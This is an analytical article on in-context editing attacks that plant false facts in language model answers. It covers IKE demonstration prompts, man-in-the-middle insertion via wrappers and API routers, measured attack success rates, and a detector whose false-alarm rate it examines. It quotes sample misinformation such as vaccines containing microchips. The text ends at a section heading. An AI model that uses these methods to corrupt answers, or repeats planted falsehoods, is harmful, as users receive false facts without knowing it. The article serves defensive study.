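# Defences against malicious in-context editing of language model outputs

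## What an in-context edit is and who can make one

An in-context edit is text that someone adds to a language model's prompt so that the model answers with a fact from that text instead of the one it learned in training. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so the old answer returns when the text is removed. Researchers developed the technique to correct outdated facts without retraining the model. It works equally well for planting false ones, and a person who asks a question through somebody else's software may never learn that the prompt contained anything besides their question.

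### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The simplest scheme is to pick the most probable token each time. For a short factual question, the first token or two usually determine the answer. After "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a model whose training data covered the French film actress should give "French" the highest probability.

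Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parametric knowledge, meaning whatever training has stored in the weights. Usually the two agree, or the prompt doesn't cover the point. Researchers call a contradiction between them a knowledge conflict, and an in-context edit is a knowledge conflict that somebody has created on purpose. Engineers can't simply remove the model's tendency to favour the prompt, because without it the model could not summarise this morning's news, answer from a document or accept a correction.

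The literature on knowledge editing writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o) for short. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, the study that first set out to detect and reverse in-context edits, use this notation to define one. A query p(s, r) names the subject and expresses the relation, as in "In which city is the Brandenburg Gate located?", and the model returns the object o, "Berlin". An edit prompt for a new object o′ goes in front of the query:

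- clean prompt: p(s, r) gives o
- edited prompt: p_edit(s, r, o′) ⊕ p(s, r) gives o′

The sign ⊕ means that one string follows the other, and "gives" means that the object has the highest probability as the next output. The edit succeeds if the answer changes from o to o′. The definition doesn't require o to be true. If a model has stored the wrong city for a monument, a successful defence would restore that wrong city, because it was the original output.

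The planted object can be harmless or harmful. For example, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the subject "vaccines" and the relation "contain" but changes the object from "antigens" to "microchips".

### The Darrieux prompt

The best-known form of in-context edit is in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a way to correct models. Changing a large model's weights takes heavy computation, can disturb unrelated facts, and is impossible for customers who reach the model over the internet. IKE therefore works through the prompt, which anyone can write. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from worked examples in the prompt.

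Each example, or demonstration, consists of a statement labelled "New Fact:" and a complete sentence, answer included, labelled "Prompt:". Youssef and colleagues print a full edit, which changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. It starts with 32 demonstrations about other people, nearly all of them French, and nearly every new fact is false. A final entry states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and repeats the sentence with "English" as the answer. The user's query follows.

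The demonstrations come in three types, which Zheng and colleagues call copy, update and retain. All three appear in the Darrieux prompt:

| Type | New fact | Completed sentence | Number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Catherine Deneuve's mother tongue is Dutch | The same sentence again, ending in "Dutch" | 4 |
| Update | Colette Darfeuil's mother tongue is Russian | Colette Darfeuil "spoke the language Russian" | 12 |
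| Retain | Daniel-Rops's mother tongue is Polish | The native language of Montesquieu is French | 16 |

A copy demonstration shows the model that it should repeat the new fact when the query uses the same words. In an update demonstration, the query is about the same person but worded differently, and the answer is still the new one, so the pattern extends to paraphrases. A retain demonstration pairs a new fact about one person with a query about another, and the usual answer shows the model that it should leave other facts unchanged. In one, the new fact is that Daniel-Rops speaks Polish, the query is about Montesquieu's language, and the answer is still French. Half of the demonstrations in the Darrieux prompt are retain demonstrations.

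Zheng and colleagues tested what each type of demonstration contributes by leaving out one type at a time. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 facts, each paired with a replacement that may be false. With all three types present, the new object was more probable than the old one on 95.2% of paraphrased queries. Without the update demonstrations, that fell to 73.8%. Queries about neighbouring subjects should keep their old answer. On these, the old object remained more probable 77.0% of the time with the full prompt, compared with 83.2% in the unedited model, but only 11.5% of the time without the retain demonstrations. Removing the copy demonstrations made almost no difference, presumably because a language model needs little teaching to repeat a sentence it has just processed.

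The choice of examples matters too. IKE picks the 32 stored examples most similar to the new fact, using a numerical measure of sentence similarity, which is why the examples in the Darrieux prompt are about people's mother tongues. When Zheng and colleagues picked examples at random, the figure for neighbouring subjects dropped from 77.0% to 45.0%. Shuffling the order of well-chosen examples lowered it by about two points.

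Attackers mostly don't need demonstrations to change the answer to a targeted question. A single sentence stating the new fact, with no demonstrations, changed GPT-J's answer in nearly every case. But the sentence alone is less precise, and it left the old answer ahead of the new one on only 37.9% of neighbouring queries. This doesn't matter to an attacker who tampers with one question at a time, because there are no neighbouring questions to affect. A service that puts the same text before every customer's query has more reason to include the retain demonstrations, because a chatbot that starts misidentifying many French people as English speakers will attract attention.

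In a sample of 100 CounterFact queries, Youssef and colleagues found that IKE raised the average input from about 8 tokens to 877. Anyone who can see the prompt, or an itemised bill for it, would easily notice the increase.

Shorter forms are common. Chen and colleagues use an in-context edit without demonstrations. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) compares IKE with a narrative prefix that begins "Imagine that..." and with a method that has the model reason step by step to the new fact, on more recent open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. IKE was still the baseline for comparison in August 2026, when *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed a better way of choosing and mixing the same three types of demonstration. Most of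 this work aims to make edits more effective for people with honest purposes, but attackers can use the same improvements.

### Who can put the text there

The threat Youssef and colleagues describe involves three parties. A user sends a query to a service, which passes it to a model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The company that hosts the model runs it and sends back the answer. The service is called a wrapper because it puts its own name and screen on someone else's model, as shopping assistants, study aids and company help desks often do. Wrappers routinely add text to queries, such as house rules, today's date or a page from the product manual, and they rarely show the user the final prompt. They need no further access to add an edit prompt.

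The operator of a wrapper can make an in-context edit without breaking into anything. An outsider needs a way into the conversation, and recent security research describes several. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a retail website that embeds a third party's chatbot by loading that party's code. Anyone who corrupts that code gains access to every chatbot conversation on the site, possibly without the retailer or its customers knowing. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists an attacker who impersonates the application and sends requests to the model in its name, and another who plants content on a web page for the model to retrieve. The web page attack doesn't require compromising the wrapper or the host.

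An attacker can also work from an API router, a relay between an application and several model companies. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs, switch between models and keep a fallback in case one fails. Encryption gives no protection against a malicious router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router ends the sender's encrypted session and opens a new one to the model company, so it can read every request in plain text. Both connections are secure against eavesdroppers, but, as *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) points out, this does not make the content authentic from end to end.

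The paper on the cost of routers cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in the wild that can steal secrets or tamper with the commands a model issues to other software. Hostile parties therefore do hold a position from which they could make in-context edits. This doesn't show that anyone uses it to plant facts, and stealing keys is surely more profitable than planting a false detail such as a wrong mother tongue.

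Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker in more detail in *Injecting Falsehoods*. They borrow the term "man in the middle" from network security, for someone who secretly relays and alters traffic between two parties. In their scenario, an honest user asks a factual question, and the attacker intercepts it on its way to the model through an API, a browser extension or a proxy. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or internal workings. The attacker also can't practise on the question first, because API calls cost money.

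Two of their observations explain why such an attack is hard to see. First, the attacker adds a false premise to the question instead of replacing it, so the model answers the real question in its usual fluent prose. If the attacker overwrote the whole query with a command to recite prepared text, the result might read oddly. Second, company gateways often attach a cryptographic signature to a model's response so that the recipient can check where it came from, but the question usually travels unsigned. An intruder who alters the question therefore gets a genuine, correctly signed answer containing the falsehood, whereas altering the answer itself would break the signature.

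Fastowski and colleagues add to a question in three ways. They append an instruction to answer wrongly, prepend a relevant false statement, or prepend an unrelated statement. Only the relevant false statement is an in-context edit in the sense used here. In their example, the question is who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The right answer is Barbara McClintock, but the model answers Marie Curie when the question follows a sentence saying that Curie won the prize in physiology.

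They also count success differently from the founding study by Youssef and colleagues, in which an edit must replace the original output, right or wrong, with one particular new object. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly without the added text, and they count any wrong answer as a successful attack. Figures from the two studies therefore measure different things, even where the added text looks similar.

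The table shows each party's position. An intruder inside the wrapper, or on a router behind it, has much the same powers as the wrapper.

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own query and the answer; the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, if the service passes them on | Their own query; which service they use |
| Wrapper | The query, the full prompt it sends, and everything the host sends back | The prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, but not the weights |
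| Host | The full prompt as it arrives, the weights, the model's internal state, all output probabilities | Anything from the prompt's arrival onwards |

The table does not show that the host may be unable to tell which words in a prompt the user wrote. The host can see the whole prompt, but its only source for that information is the wrapper. The user knows which words are their own but sees none of the rest of the prompt.

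This split determines which defences each party can use. For detection, Youssef and colleagues deliberately assume access to only the ten highest next-token probabilities, which have been available for some commercial models. For reversal, they assume full access to the model, which they list as a limitation because ordinary users will seldom have it. Even the ten probabilities may be unreliable if the wrapper made the edit, because it can also alter them before they reach the user.

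### When deleting the text is enough

The obvious remedy is to delete the added text and run the query by itself. Anyone who can do this needs nothing more elaborate, because the clean prompt produces the original output by definition, apart from randomness in how the software picks tokens.

An honest wrapper with an intruder in its supply chain is well placed to find and remove an in-context edit. It can record the prompts that actually reach the host, compare them with what its own code was supposed to send, and remove any differences. A user can make a similar check by asking the same question through another route to the same model, such as the host's own app, and comparing the two answers. This takes one extra query and a little effort, but the user must know which model the wrapper relies on and must first have some reason to be suspicious. For a fact like an actress's mother tongue,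 an encyclopaedia is quicker to check.

The remedy fails for users who can reach the model only through the wrapper, because the wrapper adds the same edit prompt when they ask again. Rewording the question does not help much either, since the update demonstrations are meant to carry the false answer over to other wordings.

It often fails for the host as well, for a different reason. A filter could easily catch IKE's "New Fact" template, but it would have more trouble with a single false sentence in a page of product information, or with a correction that the wrapper added in good faith. Zheng and colleagues' example of a useful edit is updating a president's name after an election. An honest update and a planted lie look the same to the host, and a host that threw out everything except the final question would break most of the products built on its model.

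Laboratory studies can hide this difficulty because the researcher wrote both parts of the prompt and knows where the edit ends and the query begins. Youssef and colleagues insert a reversal token at that boundary, a specially chosen token meant to make the model disregard what came before. A defender who knew where the boundary was would not need the token, because they could delete the edit. The token makes more sense for users, who can put it at the start of their query before sending it, so that any text the wrapper later adds in front comes before the token. This works only if the wrapper leaves the token alone and the model has been set up to handle it.

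### Weight edits and prompt injection

In-context edits are easy to confuse with weight edits and prompt injection. A weight edit changes the stored fact by altering the model's parameters. The attacker needs access to those parameters, and the edit affects everyone who uses the altered copy. Chen and colleagues worry about people who edit an open model and then upload it for others to download. A weight edit also leaves evidence. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports inferring the planted object from the altered weights alone, with up to 99% accuracy. An in-context edit leaves no such evidence because it doesn't change the weights. It lasts only as long as the added text stays in the prompt, so the attacker needs access to the prompt for every query. Prompt injection also adds text to what the model processes, but that text contains instructions to do something other than the user's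 task, such as revealing a password or sending an email. An in-context edit leaves the task alone and corrupts the answer, and it need not contain any instructions. The term "prompt injection" is often used more broadly, and Fastowski and colleagues apply it to all three of their attacks, including the false sentence about Marie Curie. But a defence that looks for instructions where there should be none has little to detect in a plain statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English.

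## How far an injected edit changes the answers

In the founding study, IKE changed nearly every answer. Youssef and colleagues found that the most probable next token was the same with and without the edit prompt for 1.9% of CounterFact queries on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), 2.2% on GPT-J and 0.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. A defence that did nothing would therefore score between 0.6% and 2.2% on this measure.

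The count is crude because it covers one token and includes any change, whether or not the new token begins the planted object. If the Darrieux prompt changed a model's answer from "French" to "German", the attacker would have failed to plant "English", but the query would still count as changed.

*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026), a later paper from the same group, suggests that the planted answer usually does become more probable than the original. It tested 1,000 CounterFact facts on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. With IKE, the new object was more probable than the old one in every case on all four models, and on 97% to 99% of paraphrased queries. Before any edit, it was already more probable in 7.5% to 17.1% of cases. A bare statement of the new fact did almost as well on the original wording (96% to 100%)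 but less well on paraphrases (88% to 91%). It also disturbed other facts more. On queries about neighbouring subjects, the old object remained more probable 37% to 53% of the time after a bare statement, compared with 74% to 84% after IKE. This matches what Zheng and colleagues found on GPT-J.

A model can find the new object more likely than the old one but a third object more likely still. The persuasion-token paper accounts for this by measuring how often the model generates the new object on zsRE, a set of question-answer pairs. The four models generated it 93% to 99% of the time after a bare statement, up from 27% to 42% without one.

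The persuasion tokens are learned vectors that replace IKE's demonstrations and cut the average input on Qwen 2.5 7B from 959 tokens to 58. The paper warns that shorter prompts could make attacks easier. But the tokens have to be trained into the model's vocabulary, so an attacker who controls only the prompt could not use them unless the model's host had already installed them.

### A single false sentence

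Chen and colleagues tested the bare statement as an attack on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 100 pieces of common-sense misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and 100 pieces of "long-tail" misinformation built on rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". After each edit, they asked a standard question, a rephrased one, and one that referred to the subject by another name ("immunizations" for "vaccines"). GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted object in meaning. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched.

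| Model | Common-sense, standard question | Common-sense, other name | Long-tail, standard question | Long-tail, other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 99 | 94 | 100 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 95 | 86 | 88 | 42 |
| Alpaca 7B | 94 | 92 | 96 | 59 |
| Vicuna 7B | 97 | 86 | 99 | 55 |

Before the edits, none of these figures was above 5%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense misinformation is generally easier to inject. With in-context edits, however, long-tail claims were slightly easier to inject on three of the five models when tested with the standard questions. The advantage for common-sense claims appears when the question uses another name for the subject, and some of it may come from how the questions are written. For the false claim that tachyons decay into photons, the "other name" question is what hypothetical particles decay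 into. Tachyons are only one kind of hypothetical particle, so an answer other than "photons" is little evidence that the model resisted the edit.

The high scores on standard questions are also partly due to the test's format. One question asks what boiled garlic water cures, after an edit claiming that it cures COVID-19. The sensible reply is that it cures nothing, or at least not COVID-19. But the models were instructed to answer in a single word or short phrase and add no context, which left little room to object. A chatbot free to write a paragraph might do better, or might repeat the claim and then qualify it, but this test can't show which.

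The same study injected stereotypes, with 25 cases about gender and 27 about race. In one, the planted sentence identifies the poor performer in maths as female. The model is then given a text about a girl and a boy who are new to a maths class and asked for the gender of the poor performer. The text doesn't include this information, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. On four of the models, the share of answers matching the planted stereotype rose from between 12% and 76% to between 96% and 100%. Llama 3 was again more resistant, with the share rising from 44% to 64% on gender and from 15% to 63% on race.

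These results are weaker evidence of induced prejudice than they look. The edit supplies exactly the information that the story leaves out, so the model may simply be answering from its prompt. A better test is whether planting one stereotype makes the model more biased on unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues found that weight edits did this across several kinds of bias, and that in-context edits had much less effect.

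### In-context edits against weight edits

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares in-context and weight edits on newer models, using a combination of existing datasets of misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. Edit success is the share of queries on which the model gives the planted answer. Portability is the same share for related queries, such as those that use an alias for the subject, and locality is the share of unrelated queries on which the edit leaves the answer unchanged. ROME, one of the standard weight edits, finds the part of the network that stores a fact and rewrites it.

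| Model | Method | Edit success (%) | Portability (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | IKE | 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 |
| | ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 |
| | WISE | 100 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | IKE | 77.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| | ROME | 87.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |
| | WISE | 99.4 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IKE | 87.0 | 76.3 | 54.7 |
| | ROME | 99.4 | 56.0 | 41.5 |
| | WISE | 99.9 | 95.9 | 100 |

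Before any edit, the models gave the answer that the edit was meant to plant 21% to 24% of the time, so IKE's net gain on Llama 3 is about 38 percentage points.

The edit success of IKE, an in-context method, is below ROME's on all three models, and also below that of MEMIT, another weight edit. Its portability is higher than ROME's on Mistral and Qwen but lower on Llama 3. Mao and colleagues write that in-context methods "consistently outperform parameter-based approaches in edit success and portability", but this claim depends on WISE, which the benchmark counts as an in-context method.

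It is doubtful that WISE works through demonstrations, as Mao and colleagues' description of their experiments says. Their review of earlier work places it in a broad group that uses "external modules or in-context demonstrations", and the title of the paper that introduced it refers to rethinking a model's "knowledge memory" for lifelong editing, which sounds much more like an added module. The scores also suggest a module. WISE left every unrelated answer unchanged on all three models, while IKE, which puts text in front of the query, changed between a third and nearly half of them. If WISE is a module, installing it requires access to the model itself, so its near-perfect scores don't show what a wrapper or a router could do.

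IKE's better locality does not hold for every model. On the two older models in the benchmark's appendix, IKE preserved only 38% (GPT2-XL) and 32% (Llama 2 7B) of unrelated answers, compared with 60% and 65% for ROME.

IKE succeeds in 60% of cases on Llama 3 in Mao and colleagues' tests and in 100% in the persuasion-token paper. The two papers test different facts and measure success differently. The persuasion-token paper compares the probabilities of two candidate objects, whereas Mao and colleagues require the model to produce the planted one. Mao and colleagues also use the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, as do Chen and colleagues, who likewise found it the hardest of their models to edit in context. Conversational training may give some protection, but none of these studies compared Llama 3 with and without it under the same conditions.

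### Questions that need more than one fact

Suppose an attacker injects the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the user asks who is head of state of the country where the tower stands. To answer in line with the edit, the model must combine the planted fact with information about Italy from its training. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Mao and colleagues tested IKE on questions of two to four hops and measured how often the model recalled the planted facts and how often it reached the final answer.

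| Model | Planted fact recalled (%) | Final answer reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.4 | 28.9 |

Accuracy falls steeply in every case, even under generous scoring, where a question counts as answered if the model gets any one of its paraphrases right. Strangely, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reaches the final answer more often than GPT-4. The results for the three small models and the three large ones come from separate tables with slightly different measures, so it is safer not to compare the two groups.

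A low score here should not reassure the user much, because the model may have returned to its original answer or given a third answer that is wrong under both the original and the edited facts. The benchmark results don't include how often each happened. Higher scores are also possible. PokeMQA, an in-context method designed for multi-hop questions, reached 69% on GPT-4 and 70% on DeepSeek-R1.

Planting many falsehoods at once works less well than planting one. On DeepSeek-R1, IKE's multi-hop score fell from 28.9% with one edited instance to 19.8% with 1,000 and 12.5% with all 3,000. An attacker can avoid this drop by planting one falsehood at a time.

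Mao and colleagues also argue that models accept plausible falsehoods more readily. This may be right, but their evidence doesn't establish it. They base the argument on edits that reflect real changes in the world, which led to higher multi-hop scores than invented facts did (55% against 30% for IKE on Llama 3). But about three quarters of the questions about real changes need only two hops, compared with 38% of those about invented facts, so they are easier to begin with. With IKE, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen also recalled the individual facts slightly or considerably less often when the changes were real.

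### Whether stronger models resist

GPT-4 recalled more planted facts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign that better models can be more vulnerable. The man-in-the-middle experiments by Fastowski and colleagues suggest the opposite. They attacked seven models, using only questions from three trivia and question-answering datasets that each model had already answered correctly. For the relevant false statement, GPT-4o wrote a sentence containing the right answer, then replaced that answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as Spain instead of Portugal as the country from which Angola gained independence. For the unrelated statement, they used a sentence written for a different question.

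The relevant falsehood produced a wrong answer 42.9% of the time on average, and the unrelated sentence 26.3%. Averaging their three datasets for each model gives a more revealing picture:

| Model | Wrong after a relevant falsehood (%) | Wrong after an unrelated sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.3 | 17.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 43.8 | 24.5 |
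| Mistral 7B | 50.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 69.6 | 30.3 |

A sentence stating the wrong answer caused no more errors than a sentence about something else on GPT-4o, and fewer on Llama 3.1. The planted fact therefore doesn't explain most of the errors those two models made. Some may be ordinary variation between runs, since a model can answer a question correctly once and miss it the next time. On the weaker models, though, the false content itself clearly caused additional errors.

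The two studies can both be right. IKE's demonstrations show the model a pattern of answering with the new fact, and a more capable model should be better at picking up patterns. Fastowski and colleagues' false sentence comes without demonstrations, and it contradicts a fact the model has just given correctly. Their third attack, an instruction to answer wrongly, fits this explanation. It succeeded 55.3% of the time on average and 85.3% on GPT-4o mini, which they attribute to that model being good at following instructions. A capable model may be better at resisting a false statement on its own and still be easier to mislead with instructions or demonstrations.

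All these attacks state the falsehood without supporting it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes MisBelief, a framework that fabricates evidence for a false claim. GPT-4.1 drafts several pieces of evidence, then repeatedly checks each one for conflicts with widely known facts and rewrites it to remove them while keeping the misleading story. The resulting text seems credible and is internally consistent. The framework measures how far a model comes to believe the claim, not how many answers change, so its scores aren't comparable with the percentages above. The method still matters to defenders because a filter that checks each sentence against known facts would be less likely to flag this evidence than a claim such as "vaccines contain microchips".

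The newest models attacked in the experiments whose success rates are reported here are GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025. None of the percentages covers the leading models of late 2026, and extrapolating to those models would be a guess because the two studies disagree on how a model's capability affects the attack success rate.

### The evidence that edits are stealthy

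Chen et al. and Mao et al. both describe malicious edits as stealthy because an edited model scores about as well as before on general tests. They used BoolQ and NaturalQuestions for general knowledge, GSM8K for arithmetic word problems, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This is a reasonable check for a weight edit, which stays in the model whatever the user asks. For an in-context edit, it is reasonable only if the edit prompt was placed before the test questions.

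The scores suggest that the edit prompt wasn't present during the tests. Mao and colleagues report results for IKE on Llama 2 7B, with three kinds of harmful content on four tests. All twelve averages equal the unedited model's score to the last digit, with no variation between edits. If the prompt had been present, its nearly 900 tokens of unrelated demonstrations would surely have changed a few answers. This is an inference from the scores, because neither paper states whether the prompt was there.

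Chen and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B show a similar pattern. They ran five in-context edits each for misinformation, bias and error correction. Scores on BoolQ, GSM8K and the sentence test were identical across all the edits. Only the NaturalQuestions scores varied, by a few tenths of a point, most likely because GPT-4 graded that test and none of the others. Scores with the edits differed slightly from those without, at 62.0% against 62.4% on BoolQ, but the content of the edits can't explain a difference that is the same for every edit.

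The two papers don't provide independent confirmation either. For bias injection on Llama 3, Mao and colleagues' results match Chen and colleagues' digit for digit, including the standard deviations, for ROME, fine-tuning and the in-context edit. The in-context edit is labelled IKE in one paper but is a bare statement without demonstrations in the other. The arithmetic scores also raise a question, because 99.6% is remarkably high for an 8-billion-parameter model told to give only a number.

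The locality scores are better evidence of what happens when the edit prompt stays in place. In those tests, IKE changed 34% to 45% of unrelated answers on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. That is enough to reveal a wrapper that adds the edit prompt to every query, but not an attacker who tampers only with the targeted question.

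## Detecting that a prompt has been edited

Youssef and colleagues tested whether the ten highest next-token probabilities are enough to detect an edit prompt placed before the query. Their detector uses only the probabilities, not the tokens they belong to. For the Darrieux query, its input would be ten numbers, with no indication that the largest is the probability of "English".

### The top-ten detector

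The detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. It multiplies each of the ten probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

P(edited) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀)))

If the result is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the detector labels the output "edited". Training chooses the weights that best fit labelled examples. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the less useful weights to exactly zero. The detector consists of at most eleven numbers and needs no access to the model's internal state.

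Youssef and colleagues took 2,000 queries from CounterFact and used each one both with and without an IKE edit prompt. They split the resulting 4,000 prompts evenly into training and test sets, each with equal numbers of edited and clean prompts. Because both classes contain the same queries, the detector can't score well just by telling easy facts from hard ones.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
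|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of edited prompts that set off an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On a balanced test, a detector that flagged every prompt would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. The real detector's F1 of 83% is clearly better than that, but it makes the detector seem closer to perfect than it is.

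### Why the probabilities differ

The same four researchers had already built a detector for weight edits, described in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They found that weight edits tend to make a model more confident. In unedited GPT-J, the averaged top-ten probabilities formed one peak near zero and another around 0.3. Editing shifted the upper peak to higher probabilities for the edited facts. ROME and MEND, a method that trains a second network to work out the weight changes, shifted it most. MALMEN, which is designed to make many edits at once, shifted it least.

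Youssef and colleagues expected in-context edits to have a similar effect. This is plausible because the demonstrations show the model how to use the planted answer. They also examined what each layer of GPT2-XL would output if processing stopped there. The average rank of the eventual answer kept changing up to the last layer with clean prompts, but stopped changing after layer 29 of 48 with IKE. They interpret this as the model becoming certain earlier.

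That is indirect evidence about the probabilities. The study doesn't report the detector's weights or compare average probabilities for edited and clean prompts, so its results show that the two groups differ, but not that the model is always more confident when the prompt has been edited.

In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most probable tokens after editing, so "French" could easily be on the list below "English". A user who could see these tokens and their probabilities would still not know which of the nine runners-up was the original, but Youssef and colleagues took the result as a sign that it might be recoverable.

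### An edit or just a long prompt

A serious weakness of the experiment is that the edited prompts contain hundreds of tokens of context that the clean prompts lack. The detector may be responding to the demonstrations, the presence of any answer in the prompt, or the prompt's length rather than to the planted fact.

In the early layers of GPT2-XL, the eventual answer ranked lower with IKE than without it, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to the longer input. They don't report whether length also affects the detector.

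The study reports no control that adds context without the falsehood. One such control could use the same 32 demonstrations but end with the true statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. Another could use unrelated text of the same length. If the detector flagged these prompts as often as the edited ones, it would be detecting added context.

The work on weight edits did include a control, though for a different problem. The edited and unedited facts were different, so a classifier might have learned to tell the facts apart rather than detect the edits. *Has this Fact been Edited?* therefore reports training the same kind of classifier on the same facts, using outputs from the model before any edits. Its F1 was between 46% and 51%, about chance, so the signal that the real detector used must have come from the edits.

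The missing control matters because honest wrappers also add context. If a help desk adds the product manual page that answers a customer's question, the model should be confident in that answer. A detector that reacts to this confidence would flag a correct, well-sourced reply. Youssef and colleagues trained and tested their detector only on full IKE prompts, so it might also miss a single false sentence.

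Training the detector requires examples of the model's output on clean prompts. A user who can get these examples could compare them with the wrapper's answers and would not need a detector. The detector makes more sense if somebody else trains it once for a particular model and gives it to users who have access only to the wrapper.

Those users would still need the probabilities. Youssef and colleagues cite GPT-3.5 as a commercial model that supplied the top ten. *Has this Fact been Edited?* suggests that if a service withholds them, users could in theory approximate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each first token appears. Estimating a probability of 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 repetitions, and the smaller probabilities on the list need many more for the same relative accuracy.

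### How many alarms would be right

Half of the prompts in the test were edited. The share would surely be much smaller in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

The false-alarm rate, the share of clean prompts that the detector flags, can be calculated from the published figures. The test set for Llama 3.1 8B had 1,000 edited and 1,000 clean prompts. A recall of 86.10% means that the detector caught 861 edited prompts. These made up 80.17% of all alarms, so there were 1,074 alarms, of which 213 were false, giving a false-alarm rate of about 21%. The same calculation gives 17% for GPT-J and 11% for GPT2-XL.

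Suppose that 1% of prompts are edited, or 100 out of 10,000. The detector catches 86 of these, but it also flags about 2,109 of the 9,900 clean prompts. Only 86 of its 2,195 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of edited prompts.

| Share of prompts edited | Correct alarms per 10,000 prompts | False alarms per 10,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are right |
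|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,305 | 1,065 | 80% |
| 10% | 861 | 1,917 | 31% |
| 1% | 86 | 2,109 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 2,128 | 0.4% |

The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share. The calculation also assumes that clean prompts are bare queries, as they were in the test. If the detector reacts to any added context, the false-alarm rate among customers of an honest help desk could be far above 21%.

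An alarm that is right 4% of the time still raises the chance of an edit from 1% to 4%. That could be a reason to check the answer, but it would be a poor reason to block the answer or accuse the wrapper. If each alarm triggered a reversal token, about a fifth of clean prompts would receive one needlessly. A defender can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more edits. For half of all alarms to be right when 1% of prompts are edited, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% with recall unchanged. The published scores don't show how close the detector could get to this.

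### Unfamiliar edits

An attacker can choose an editing method that the detector's training didn't cover. As part of EditRisk-Bench, Mao and colleagues trained a lightweight classifier on the outputs and internal representations of GPT2-XL to detect edits. They report that it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and that output probabilities alone were enough to detect IKE. But they add that such detectors need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to others. Their text gives no scores for detectors applied to an unfamiliar method, so it is hard to judge how much performance drops.

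*Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves transfer between editing methods to future work, but it does test transfer between datasets with the same method. Detectors were trained on edits from one dataset and tested on edits from another, using an instruction-tuned version of the original model. For ROME, F1 stayed between 83% and 91%. For MALMEN, a detector trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact scored 26% on GPT-J and 7% on GPT2-XL, where it caught almost none of the edits. These detectors also used the model's internal representations, which the top-ten detector doesn't have.

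The results, which concern weight edits, show that a good score on one dataset may not carry over to another. They don't show that the in-context detector would fail in the same way, but Youssef and colleagues used only CounterFact for that detector. They explain that IKE needs demonstrations with the same relation as the edited fact, and these are hard to find in other datasets.

### Finding the passage responsible

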